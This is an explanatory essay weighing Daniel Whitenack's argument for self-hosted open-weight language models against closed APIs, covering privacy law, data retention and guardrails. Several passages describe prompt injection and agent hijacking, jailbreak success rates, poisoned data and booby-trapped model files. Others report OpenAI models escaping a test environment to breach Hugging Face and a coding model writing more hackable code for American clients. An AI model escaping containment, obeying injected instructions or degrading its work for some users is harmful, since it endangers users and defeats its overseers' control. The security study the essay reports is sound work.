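# Daniel Whitenack's case for private, self-hosted open models over closed APIs

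## Ways to run a language model, and where Whitenack started in 2023

A large language model is an AI system that replies to text with text, as ChatGPT does. The easiest way for an organisation to use one is to send its questions and documents over the internet to the company that built the model. Daniel Whitenack, founder and chief executive of the software company Prediction Guard, thinks this is the wrong default for many organisations. Since 2023 he has argued, in talks and on podcasts, that anyone with sensitive data, legal duties or a strong need for control should run openly published models on machines they own or trust.

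Whitenack earned a doctorate in physics at Purdue University before moving into AI, according to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Daniel Whitenack*. He told the hosts of Intel's *AI Development* that he then worked as a data scientist at startups, on problems including fraud detection and pricing. At SIL International, a language non-profit, he applied machine learning to languages that the technology industry mostly ignores, and he contributed to Masakhane, a collaborative project on translation for African languages. He co-hosts the podcast *Practical AI* with Chris Benson, an AI researcher at the defence company Lockheed Martin. He founded Prediction Guard in January 2023.

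Whitenack has a commercial interest in what he recommends. His company, Prediction Guard, earns its money from organisations that want to run AI privately and keep a check on it, and it raised $3.7 million in seed funding in May 2025. It also gives *Practical AI* "operational support", according to the show's closing credits, so the podcast isn't neutral either. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but his claims about cost and performance need a second source.

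### Four ways to reach the same model

Many people have heard of "open" and "closed" models but don't know how they differ in practice. Whitenack finds this confusion widespread, and he and Benson try to clear it up in the "Model Wars" episode of *Practical AI* from May 2026. They use the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. One version of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, has 70 billion of them. To use the parameters, the developer has to load them into code that lays out the model's structure and does the arithmetic needed to take in text and produce new text. Anyone who has both the parameters and the code can run the model, while others have to send their requests to someone who can.

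The simplest way to use a language model is through the developer's own app. On DeepSeek's website, for example, a user opens an account and types into a chat window, and DeepSeek's servers run the model and the rest of the product. DeepSeek receives every prompt, meaning the text that the user sends, and can log it. It can also switch to a newer version of the model or change the model's hidden instructions at any time.

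An API lets one program send requests to another without a chat window, so a company can build the model into its help desk or billing system. The company's software sends a prompt to DeepSeek's address and gets the output back. Privacy is much the same as with the chat window, because the model still runs on DeepSeek's machines, and DeepSeek can still read the text, log it and alter the model. DeepSeek's terms and the laws that apply to it determine what it may do with the logs, but the customer cannot check what it actually does.

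The biggest change comes when DeepSeek publishes the weights. Developers mostly do this on Hugging Face, an online library of models, under licences that range from permissive to quite restrictive. Anyone who accepts the licence can then download this open-weight model and run it. An organisation that runs it on hardware or a cloud account it controls is self-hosting. The prompt never reaches DeepSeek, the organisation decides what to log, and the model stays the same until the organisation replaces it or trains it further on its own examples, which is called fine-tuning. If the cloud account is with Amazon, though, the organisation still has to trust Amazon, which owns the hardware.

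Published weights also let other companies run the models for customers, which is called managed hosting. Amazon runs a DeepSeek model on its Bedrock service, Together AI runs open-weight models in much the same way, and customers connect to either one roughly as they would to DeepSeek's own API. The host takes over DeepSeek's role. On Bedrock, Amazon's servers process the prompt, Amazon could log it, and Amazon chooses which versions to offer and when to retire them. A customer who dislikes Amazon's choices can use the same weights through another host or self-host them.

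With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, as Anthropic does with Claude, and customers normally get only the app and the API. Whitenack adds that the vendor would never deliberately let the weights leave its infrastructure. That is a little too strong, since Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's Bedrock and OpenAI sells its GPT models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. This matters for his argument because to a hospital that already keeps its records with Amazon, an open-weight model and a closed one may look about equally private if both run on Bedrock, although the hospital could take only the open-weight model's weights elsewhere.

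Openness and privacy are separate properties. Someone typing into DeepSeek's chat window is using an open-weight model but has no more control over the text than someone typing into ChatGPT. Whitenack's recommendation requires both published weights and a trustworthy place to run them. In 2023 he had worked out much more about the weights than about where to run them.

### The first version of the case

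Prediction Guard began as a way to help developers who had too many models to choose from. Prediction Guard's *Automatically configure your AI integrations!*, apparently its earliest product page, still has Latin placeholder text instead of customer testimonials. The company offered to test hundreds of models from OpenAI, Cohere, Hugging Face and elsewhere, pick the best one for the customer's task, and switch to the next best if the first stopped responding. It promised that customers wouldn't get locked in to one provider, but made no pitch about sensitive data or self-hosting.

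By late May, Whitenack was pitching his new company on control and compliance in a *Practical AI* interview with his co-host, Benson. Metacast's directory entry, *Controlled and compliant AI applications* (2023), lists it as episode 225, dated 31 May. In the show notes, Benson and Whitenack list what scares corporate lawyers, finance departments and security staff about language models. Models hallucinate, which means they state false things fluently. They cost money, and they often don't comply with rules such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Companies also fear leaks of trade secrets and personal information, and prompt injection, in which someone feeds a model text that makes it disregard its operator's instructions. The remedy in the notes is compliant systems "driven by open access models" and by various kinds of software wrapped around them.

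Whitenack gave the longer argument in *Controlled and Compliant AI Applications* (Whitenack, 2023), a talk to the MLOps Community, a group for engineers who run machine learning in working products. The group posted it on 6 July 2023. He started with an annoying result from a model he had asked to label the sentiment of a text. The model returned a label he thought was wrong, followed by a lot of text he hadn't asked for. He called this "text vomit", and a program that needs a single word can't do much with it.

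Whitenack then turned to cost and legal concerns. Most commercial APIs charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word, so costs add up for a company that extracts data from many documents. A company that has spent years making its systems secure and compliant may also undo that work by connecting an outside API with "suspect terms and conditions" about how the vendor will use the data. In health care, HIPAA requires a hospital and a vendor to sign a business associate agreement before the vendor handles patient data for the hospital. Whitenack said he had nothing against OpenAI and called its models amazing.

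Only some of these complaints are reasons to prefer open-weight models. Where a model runs, and on whose terms, determines who can see the data and whether a hospital can lawfully use the model, and it also affects the cost. Hallucination, messy output and prompt injection affect open and closed models alike. Open models in 2023 were, if anything, harder to get clean output from. Whitenack praised two tools, Guardrails and Microsoft's Guidance, that engineers were using to get clean, structured answers from a model. He said both worked very well with OpenAI but needed extra custom work with open models such as Falcon.

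He described how people were handling each problem. Guardrails enforces structure by checking the model's answer against a specification and prompting the model again if something is missing. ReLLM, a project by Matt Rickard, works while the model is writing its answer. The model writes one token at a time, and ReLLM blocks every next token that couldn't fit the required pattern, so the model can't produce a badly formed answer. To deal with hallucination, engineers could send the same prompt several times, with the model's randomness turned up, and take a majority vote. This works for numbers and labels but is awkward for paragraphs, since two correct paragraphs rarely match. Or they could have a second model score whether the facts in the answer agree with the source text.

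In July 2023, Whitenack saw companies handling compliance in one of three ways. Some ignored the risk and went ahead with language models. Some banned the models or kept certain data away from them, which he thought was also a liability because the market would leave these companies behind. Others hosted private models, and had to learn about GPUs, the specialised chips that run them, and how to scale up the service. He is now known for recommending private hosting, but at the time he presented it as one of the three approaches, with its own difficulties.

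Whitenack proposed a single, standard API for both open and closed models. Prediction Guard would host the open models in a compliant way, and its checks and formatting would work the same with any model. He demonstrated this with an Instagram post from his wife's candle company and Camel, an open model with five billion parameters. When he asked what kind of post it was, Camel gave a rambling response. He then restricted the output to two categories, and the model classified the post as a product announcement. When he restricted the output to a whole number, it gave the number of new products as two. He also turned on the consistency and factuality checks and asked how many giraffes the post mentioned, and the system returned an error instead of a number.

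The giraffe question is a good demonstration but an easy test. Repeated sampling catches errors when a model's answers vary. A model that gives the same wrong number every time will pass the vote, leaving only the second model to catch the error, and that model can also be wrong. The talk doesn't show how often the checks fail on a real workload, because Whitenack showed only one post and a handful of questions.

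In the discussion afterwards, the host asked Whitenack what had surprised him. He said that a competent engineer could assemble existing tools into something reasonable for one model, but would have to do it again when the next project called for a different model. In 2023 his company was really selling a way to avoid this repeated work, and customers could use it with open models, closed models or both.

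Prediction Guard mostly sold managed hosting. Its product page from this period, *Controlled and compliant AI applications!*, offered Falcon, MPT, Camel, Pythia and OpenAI's models through one API, priced by the volume of predictions. The company promised not to store customers' data, but customers of the hosted service still had to send their text to a firm a few months old and trust it to keep that promise. The company also listed OpenAI's models among those it would host. OpenAI had not released the weights of its GPT models, so requests for them must have gone on to OpenAI or one of its cloud partners. Customers who wanted a self-hosted deployment or HIPAA compliance had to contact the sales team.

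Whitenack already leaned towards open models because they were the only ones his company could run itself, and so the only ones whose handling of data it could vouch for. He had less evidence of their quality. Prediction Guard claimed on the same page that guiding the structure of the output would lift open models "to GPT levels", but it gave no measurements.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from an Intel hackathon for startups. Wirz, in *Derisking LLMs for Enterprise*, reports that the team moved its platform, by then covering more than 15 models, onto an Intel server and fine-tuned Camel to extract information from text. One customer, a hospice charity, wanted to extract details from recorded interviews between caregivers and patients to help with paperwork. A prototype built on OpenAI's models had taken 20 minutes to process a transcript, and the fine-tuned Camel took less than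 one. That is a large gain, on the sort of data a charity should hesitate to send to outside companies. But Wirz, an Intel employee writing about an Intel partner, gives no accuracy figures, and a rough prototype is easy for a tuned system to beat.

After that, Whitenack's pitch gradually put more emphasis on full self-hosting. In an undated Intel customer story, *Prediction Guard De-Risks LLM Applications*, he described separate deployments for clients with especially sensitive data, but these still ran on Intel's cloud. By his 2024 interview with Intel, he was talking about manufacturers that run models at the plant and health companies that keep them inside their own network. Prediction Guard's *About Us* dates the company's launch for enterprise customers to July 2023, the month of the MLOps talk. Above that history, a newer sales line advertises private AI systems "in your own infrastructure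 behind your firewall".

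## 2024 and 2025: the argument for open models inside the company's network

By the summer of 2024 Whitenack had a better reason for preferring open models than the fact that his company could host them. He gave it on Open at Intel, the chipmaker's podcast for open-source developers. Audible dates the episode, Intel's *AI Development and Guardrails* (2024), to 28 August 2024. His interviewers, Katherine Druckman and Ezequiel Lanza, had little reason to argue with him, since both promote open source for Intel and Prediction Guard was running its models on Intel's chips.

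### Filters the customer cannot see

Whitenack told the Intel hosts that vendors such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere sell a finished product. He said they filter and change what goes into their models and what comes out, and that customers will never be able to see how. He granted that the output is very good and that the filtering can protect people. But he said it can also mean that "you get moderated and you don't know why", or that a customer gets a strange answer and has no way to find out what caused it.

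He gave no example, but suppose a hospital uses a closed model to summarise notes on assault victims, and a hidden filter softens the violent details. The hospital's engineers see only a vague summary, so they may spend days rewriting the prompt when the filter is the problem.

An open model gives its user what Whitenack called "raw access", without a vendor's filters. Without the protection of those filters, the user has to add guardrails.

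"Raw" is a little too strong, because developers also train some filtering into the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found both kinds of filtering when it examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with no safeguards added, as a self-hosting company might. GLM-5.2 still refused most openly malicious hacking requests. Someone who holds the weights can remove such refusals, which a customer of a closed model can't do. This gives a self-hosting company real control over the model, but it gives the same control to a hostile employee with access to the weights.

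### Checking the question and the answer

Lanza asked how guardrails fit into a working system, and Whitenack described a chatbot that uses Wikipedia to answer questions about the Linux operating system. In the basic version, software finds the paragraph that best matches the user's question and adds it to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from it. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

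Whitenack would put two checks in front of the model. One scans both the question and the retrieved paragraph for personal information, such as a user's name, so that it doesn't reach the model. The other estimates how likely the prompt is to be an injection. "When was Linux first released?" would score low. The system could block a prompt that scores high, such as a demand to ignore all instructions and hand over the root password, which gives full control of a machine.

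He would also check the model's answer. A factual consistency check compares the answer with the Wikipedia paragraph and can block it if the two disagree. A toxicity check looks for abuse. This matters more in customer support, where an angry customer may curse at the chatbot and the company doesn't want the chatbot to curse back.

These checks have gaps. The consistency check only measures agreement with the paragraph, so a false answer passes if Wikipedia is wrong or the software fetched the wrong paragraph. In Whitenack's example, the injection check guards against a malicious user, but an attacker can also hide instructions in a document or email that the model will read later. When the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as sending email, security researchers call this agent hijacking. Whitenack did worry about agents. He imagined one that updates a profile through a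 web browser, and an attacker who gets it to change the root password and lock the owner out.

He didn't expect these problems to go away. He compared models to college interns, who need clear instructions and still make mistakes, and said there would always be some way to attack them. The evidence so far supports him. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Attempts succeeded far more often against some models than others, so the choice of model still matters even with guardrails.

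### Unsafe code, poisoned data and "model debt"

Druckman asked whether open models are safer because anyone can look for bugs in them, as with open-source code. Whitenack thought the comparison was confusing, because a model is both code and data. The code that runs it can contain vulnerabilities. Even a well-maintained library such as Hugging Face's Transformers has a setting that lets a new model run code the maintainers haven't yet added to the library. The data is harder to inspect. Developers may have trained the model on "poisoned" sources, meaning inaccurate, biased or harmful ones, and nobody can find these by reading 70 billion parameters. He recommended Dioptra, a testing tool from NIST, the US standards agency.

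Whitenack also argued against what he called "model debt", which a company takes on when it builds everything around one model and then can't easily switch to a better one. The term echoes technical debt in software, where a shortcut today makes changes harder later. He therefore wanted standard components that work with any model. Prediction Guard was contributing its guardrails to the Open Platform for Enterprise AI, a consortium that includes Intel and publishes such components.

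Later tests give some support to the idea. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt format supplied by Z.ai, so a company that swaps models can lose quality by keeping its old prompts. The rankings also change quickly. In September 2025, CAISI found that a comparable US model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. By May 2026, DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest US rival on five of seven tests (CAISI, 2026). The next month Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

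But model debt is really an argument for buying or building a neutral layer to connect to models, not for using open ones. Prediction Guard sells such a layer. A company that uses one to connect to three closed vendors avoids the debt just as well. Whitenack's own example of a sensible mix included OpenAI's models alongside Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi-3.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

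In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and its app topped the app store charts. Companies wanted to know whether they could use R1 without sending their data to China. On 28 January, Whitenack answered in *A whale (like deepseek)* (2025) that this depends on how they run the model. Three days later he and Benson discussed the subject in Practical AI's *Deep-dive into DeepSeek* (2025), and the show notes link to his post.

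Whitenack agreed with the critics about the DeepSeek app, whose privacy policy stated that the company collects large amounts of personal information and stores it in China. He added that every online service, including ChatGPT, stores and processes its users' data in ways they can't control. None of this applies to someone who downloads the model's weights from Hugging Face, which has no connection with DeepSeek. People usually run the weights with the Transformers library, whose code anyone can read.

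A file of parameters can still be dangerous, because some file formats let an attacker hide a program that runs when the file loads. Whitenack recommended the safetensors format, which is built to prevent this. He also wrote that DeepSeek's models needed no third-party code, except the largest version of R1, which was the one people were excited about. The Transformers library didn't support it yet, so users had to let it run outside code. He advised companies to avoid it for the time being and use the "Distill" versions, which were smaller, weaker models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

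Whitenack's strongest argument is that a company can run the model on a server whose firewall blocks all outgoing traffic, so even malicious code can't send the data out. He concluded that China was "100% no[t]" monitoring people who self-host the Distill versions, unless their own staff left some other way in.

This part of his case has held up well. The University of Notre Dame's *DeepSeek Explained* makes the same distinction. Notre Dame has not approved DeepSeek's API, but people may run the downloaded models on their own hardware, preferably on devices with limited internet access. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, a critic of the US government's DeepSeek tests, points out that the government's 2025 report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in the models.

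### What a firewall does not stop

Whitenack wrote that leaks to China aren't the only danger, and he recommended his company's platform for dealing with the others. Evidence since then suggests that the other dangers are substantial.

Some of the danger comes from downloading the model. The security company Protect AI found nothing worrying in the code that accompanied DeepSeek's original model, but it found altered versions of DeepSeek models on Hugging Face that could run arbitrary code when loaded. An employee who downloads one of these by mistake may install an attacker's program inside the company's network. Hugging Face itself is also a target. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses reports in 2026 that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face's infrastructure. Self-hosting ends a company's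 daily dependence on a model vendor's servers, but the company still depends on Hugging Face's servers when it downloads a model.

A model can also be easy to manipulate wherever it runs. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones and published the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (30 September 2025). Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

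The government had an agenda in these tests. The US commerce secretary used the announcement to call foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and Hartford calls the report a hit piece. Still, gaps this large are hard to explain as framing, and a company with a DeepSeek agent should take them seriously. Blocking outgoing traffic would help, since a hijacked agent couldn't send stolen passwords to anyone outside. But the agent could still delete files or mislead staff, and many agents need access to email and the web to be useful.

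This weakness varies among open models, though. In CAISI's 2026 tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than closed American ones. The comparison favours the closed models in one respect, because CAISI tested them with their vendors' outer safeguards on and GLM-5.2 with none. Those safeguards are the hidden filters Whitenack complained about. A company that gives them up needs replacements at least as good, and he hasn't published figures showing that Prediction Guard's are.

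The most worrying risk is a model that does slightly worse work for some users. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did, though that may not matter much to a factory that uses one to sort invoices. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the task was an application for a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. The harm to the contractor is much the same whether someone planted this behaviour or the model picked it up from its training data. Self-hosting doesn't prevent it, because a company can keep all its data in the building, pass every privacy check, and still install the weak code.

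In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. It also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance. If that is right, a company that follows Whitenack's advice and wants the best value will often end up with a Chinese model. It can test the exact weights it uses, which won't change afterwards, but it has to know what to test for.

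### Private from whom?

Whitenack's case is strongest when the model runs inside the customer's own network, but that isn't the only arrangement Prediction Guard sells. The Q&A on its sign-up page describes three. In the shared managed cloud, customers send prompts to a common set of models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek families. In a single-tenant deployment, one customer has the system to itself and can choose the models. A customer can also self-host the platform and keep it air-gapped.

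As in 2023, Prediction Guard promises not to store customers' data, and it adds that it doesn't log or cache prompts and couldn't train models on them. This is easy to believe for an air-gapped system, because Prediction Guard never receives the data. But "couldn't" is too strong for the managed cloud, where prompts pass through software that Prediction Guard controls and could change to store them. The company repeats the promise in *Secure, HIPAA-Compliant AI* and offers a business associate agreement, but it cites no outside audit on either page.

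A hospital that uses Prediction Guard's managed service is relying on a vendor's word, which Whitenack warns against when the vendor is OpenAI. One reason to trust Prediction Guard more is that it doesn't train large models of its own, so it has less use for the data. But it's also a much smaller company with less to spend on security. A single-tenant system separates customers from each other, but if Prediction Guard operates it, the hospital still has to trust Prediction Guard.

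The managed service also involved a second company. Intel's *Scaling Prediction Guard's Privacy-Conserving LLM Platform* describes how Prediction Guard ran its models on Intel's Gaudi 2 AI chips, in Intel's cloud. The server waited briefly for requests to arrive, up to a tenth of a second in the sample code, and then ran them as one batch. It padded the prompts to the same length because the chip works fastest when input shapes stay constant. It also spread the work over several copies of the model.

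Intel reported up to twice the throughput of Nvidia's A100 on some models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. For Neural-Chat-7B, a small model with seven billion parameters, the first token arrived after 174 milliseconds on average, against 200 milliseconds to 3.68 seconds at competing hosts. These figures are now dated, and the A100 came out in 2020. The twofold gain was also a maximum, and applied only to some models. Intel was advertising its own chip, and had ties to Whitenack's podcast, Practical AI, whose episode *Gaudi processors & Intel's AI portfolio* featured two Intel guests and promoted an Intel conference. The results show that a small company could serve open models quickly without Nvidia's chips, but not how fast the same models would run in a customer's server room.

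### Field medics and a charge without evidence

Prediction Guard's *Fact-checked AI assistance for field medics* describes SimWerx, a customer with good reasons to want both privacy and guardrails. SimWerx makes an assistant for medics who treat people before they reach a hospital, in war zones, ambulances and disaster areas. The assistant works like the Linux chatbot, but with much more at stake. It combines the patient's vital signs with passages from care guidelines, such as how to treat a haemorrhage, and an open model uses them to write advice. Prediction Guard's consistency check then compares the advice with reference material.

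John Chapman of SimWerx says in the case study that medics need speed and accuracy, and that Intel and Prediction Guard directly help his company provide timely support. Prediction Guard claims that its checks catch hallucinations before anyone sees them. Neither gives figures for errors caught, errors missed or response time. Advice can agree with the haemorrhage guideline and still be wrong for a patient whose more urgent problem is a brain injury. The case study mentions "private model hosting" without specifying where the model runs, which matters to a medic with no signal.

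In May 2025 Whitenack made a broader charge against the industry in *$3.7M in Seed Funding for Prediction Guard to Accelerate Growth*, which announced his company's seed round. He wrote that AI companies "have a track record of exposing sensitive data", leaking intellectual property and profiting from their customers' knowledge. He named no company and cited no incident, court case or study. The closest support in the announcement is a quotation from Phil Jung, a partner at Sovereign's Capital, which led the round. Jung says that worry about data security is the main thing that keeps large companies from adopting AI widely. He may be right, but that worry doesn't show that leaks are common, and his firm had just invested in a company that sells protection against them.

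To show that self-hosting is safer in practice, Whitenack would need to compare how often self-hosted systems and closed APIs expose data. A list of vendor leaks wouldn't be enough, because companies that run their own servers also get hacked, and a manufacturer with two IT staff may protect its data worse than a large vendor does.

### Remote but confidential

Some organisations can't run the model on their own machines or their users'. Chris Aquino, an engineer at the email program Thunderbird, discussed this with Whitenack and Benson on Practical AI in autumn 2025. His team was building an AI assistant that would keep users' email private. The team first used one large model for everything, then split the work among several. It also chose to encrypt data locally and to use "remote (but confidential) inference" (inference means running a model to get an answer).

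Confidential inference generally relies on special hardware in the host's data centre. The user's device encrypts the prompt, and only a protected area of the processor can decrypt it, so the host's staff can't read it while the model works. Before sending anything, the device can request a signed report of the software running on the hardware, and stop if the report doesn't match the expected software.

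Whitenack usually offers a choice between trusting a vendor and running the model oneself. This hardware protection is an option between the two, and it could improve his own company's managed service by letting customers check part of what they now take on trust. They would still have to trust the chipmaker and the people who wrote the approved software, and security researchers have broken this kind of protection before. The prompt also still has to cross a network, so air-gapped sites can't use this option.

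## The 2026 guidance: which data must stay inside, and what self-hosting costs

In May 2026 Prediction Guard updated two long guides for companies deciding where to run their AI. Neither names an author, so they give the company's position and not necessarily Whitenack's. *Do you need a self-hosted AI?* (2026) is a diagnostic for companies that haven't decided yet. *Self-hosted vs. third-party deployment* (2026) is a technical guide for the engineers and security staff who must defend the decision to an auditor. Both end by inviting readers to book a call with the company.

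### Five questions, and a clinic that fails two of them

The diagnostic asks a company five things about each use it has in mind:

- Will the prompts contain sensitive data, such as patient records, card numbers, trade secrets or restricted government documents?
- Does a law or contract require the data to stay in one country or network?
- What happens if the vendor raises its prices or retires the model?
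- Does the company employ people who can run a model?
- Could its filters and policies move with it to another vendor?

Prediction Guard recommends an external API for public or harmless data, such as marketing copy and summaries of published documents. It also recommends one for prototypes, because the idea may not work and an idle API costs nothing. It calls self-hosting impractical for companies that can't afford the hardware or lack the staff. A reliable service, it says, needs three people, at least part-time: one to deploy and test the models, one to run the servers and one to manage the incoming data.

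These answers can conflict. A small clinic with patient records and no engineers should self-host based on the question about data, but not based on the question about staff. Prediction Guard doesn't say which should take priority. Many small medical practices must be in this position, and they need to know whether the law really rules out an external API.

The questions about lock-in extend Whitenack's point about "model debt" to filters and policies. Prediction Guard fairly objects that Microsoft's content filters work only with models on Azure, and that Amazon's can check models elsewhere but keep their settings in Amazon's console. The technical guide promises only that a customer's settings will carry over between models "within the same control plane", meaning the software that Prediction Guard sells, so a customer who leaves Prediction Guard may also have to rebuild them.

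### Patient data can go to an outside vendor

Prediction Guard says at the start of the diagnostic that readers can't send patient data through an external API "without creating legal exposure, not just technical risk". It later accepts that an outside service can comply with HIPAA if the vendor signs a business associate agreement (BAA) and has suitable safeguards. In the closing checklist, it says anyone who handles patient data needs self-hosting, and doesn't mention the BAA.

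The US health department, HHS, allows hospitals to use cloud services "of any configuration" for patient data if they sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with the provider and follow the other HIPAA rules, including analysing the risks of the particular service. The provider becomes directly liable if it misuses the data or fails to protect it. HHS wrote this guidance about cloud computing in general and last reviewed it in January 2023, but the same rules apply to an API that processes patient records for a hospital.

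The big vendors do sign these agreements. OpenAI lets eligible API customers accept a standard BAA in their account settings, without an enterprise contract, once they have some history of using the API. It doesn't offer one for ChatGPT Business. Anthropic describes a similar process in *API and data retention*.

Staying within what the BAA covers is harder. Anthropic's BAA covers ordinary requests to Claude through a HIPAA-enabled account, but not batch processing, stored files or running code on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic blocks most requests that use an excluded feature. OpenAI excludes web search with live internet access. Both companies leave the hospital responsible for its own compliance, so a hospital with a signed BAA can still break the law by turning on a feature the agreement doesn't cover.

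Prediction Guard makes much the same point in the technical guide but gets a detail wrong, at least for the API. It says, for example, that OpenAI's BAA doesn't cover image generation, but in January OpenAI (2026) had listed it among the API services eligible for patient data.

Cook (2026), a consultant with no stake in Prediction Guard, also prefers local models. *HIPAA compliant AI* argues that running AI on one's own hardware is the best way to comply, because the cloud options are restrictive, expensive and full of paperwork. Cook thinks small companies may gain the most, since they are least able to handle the bureaucracy. Prediction Guard gives nearly the opposite advice to companies without the staff for self-hosting, but the two have different systems in mind. Cook describes a model on one good graphics card or a recent Mac, which might suit a single doctor, while Prediction Guard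 describes a service that a whole organisation relies on. Some of Cook's complaints are also out of date, since Anthropic has made its BAA easier to get and extended it to more products.

Tejas Mathai, a scientist at the US National Institutes of Health, says in the Radiological Society of North America's *An Additional Layer of Security Against Privacy-Related Risks* that hospitals should either make sure outside vendors comply with HIPAA or run models behind their own firewall. That seems right to me as a statement of the legal position, and it makes self-hosting optional.

 

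Prediction Guard's treatment of European data has the same problem. The company correctly says that a European business needs standard contractual clauses, or another approved mechanism, before it sends personal data to the United States. A business can meet that requirement with a contract too, yet Prediction Guard calls self-hosting "a compliance requirement".

Its case is stronger when a contract specifies where data must be processed. OpenAI can store customers' content in ten regions, but in most of them, including Canada and Japan, it doesn't promise to run the model there. A Canadian agency whose contract forbids processing abroad couldn't use that service, but it could use a Canadian host or its own servers. Defence work can be stricter, but only an air-gapped site rules out every outside service. Prediction Guard accepts "appropriately authorized environments" as an alternative to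 self-hosting even for restricted government documents and export-controlled weapons data.

### What the vendors keep

By default, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains its models on data from business customers who use the API, though companies often worry about this. The vendors' logs are a more realistic concern. OpenAI normally keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers can get "zero data retention". Prediction Guard's claim in the diagnostic that customers "have no control" over retention is therefore too strong.

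But the vendor can change the terms. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, even for customers who had zero retention for older ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, someone trying to get past a model's refusals may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Staff can't read the stored text by default, but a small group of reviewers can if an automated system flags it. Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years.

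Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention rule, and its competitor OpenAI saw an opportunity. On 19 August, OpenAI announced a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the text stays on servers the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic was backing away from its rule, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic now offers some customers a temporary exemption while it introduces a similar system, but in *Covered Models* it reserves the right to withdraw the exemption.

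This episode supports Whitenack's case better than anything in the two guides. A bank that had promised its own clients zero retention had to either negotiate or give up the newest Claude models for the summer. A hospital could keep using them under a BAA, because HIPAA doesn't require zero retention. Neither would have needed to follow the argument if it had used a self-hosted model.

A court can also override a vendor's promise. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data", including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order forced it to abandon its commitments to users.

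The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and didn't affect zero-retention API customers because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but in October the company was still holding some data from April to September. In November it was fighting a separate order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that this second order didn't affect business or API customers.

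So an ordinary API customer's data stayed in storage for months because of a lawsuit that didn't involve them. Self-hosting prevents this, but a judge can still order a company to preserve its own logs when someone sues it. Prediction Guard also advises companies to log their prompts and answers thoroughly and keep the logs for years. A company that follows this advice may store a far larger amount of sensitive text than one that uses a zero-retention API.

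### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk

In the technical guide, Prediction Guard cites a dispute between Anthropic and the US government as evidence against closed vendors, but describes it poorly. It says the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk "specifically because" its governance was "non-configurable, non-transparent, and outside the user's control".

The dispute was over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the appeals court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk. Prediction Guard is partly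 right, because the limits were outside the Pentagon's control. But they were also highly transparent, because they were written into the contract.

The government's motives are in dispute too. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each action in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin paused the measures in March, writing that they "appear designed to punish Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that she ruled them illegal in August. A Pentagon memo had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", according to the legal publisher Chambers. But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made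 under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk.

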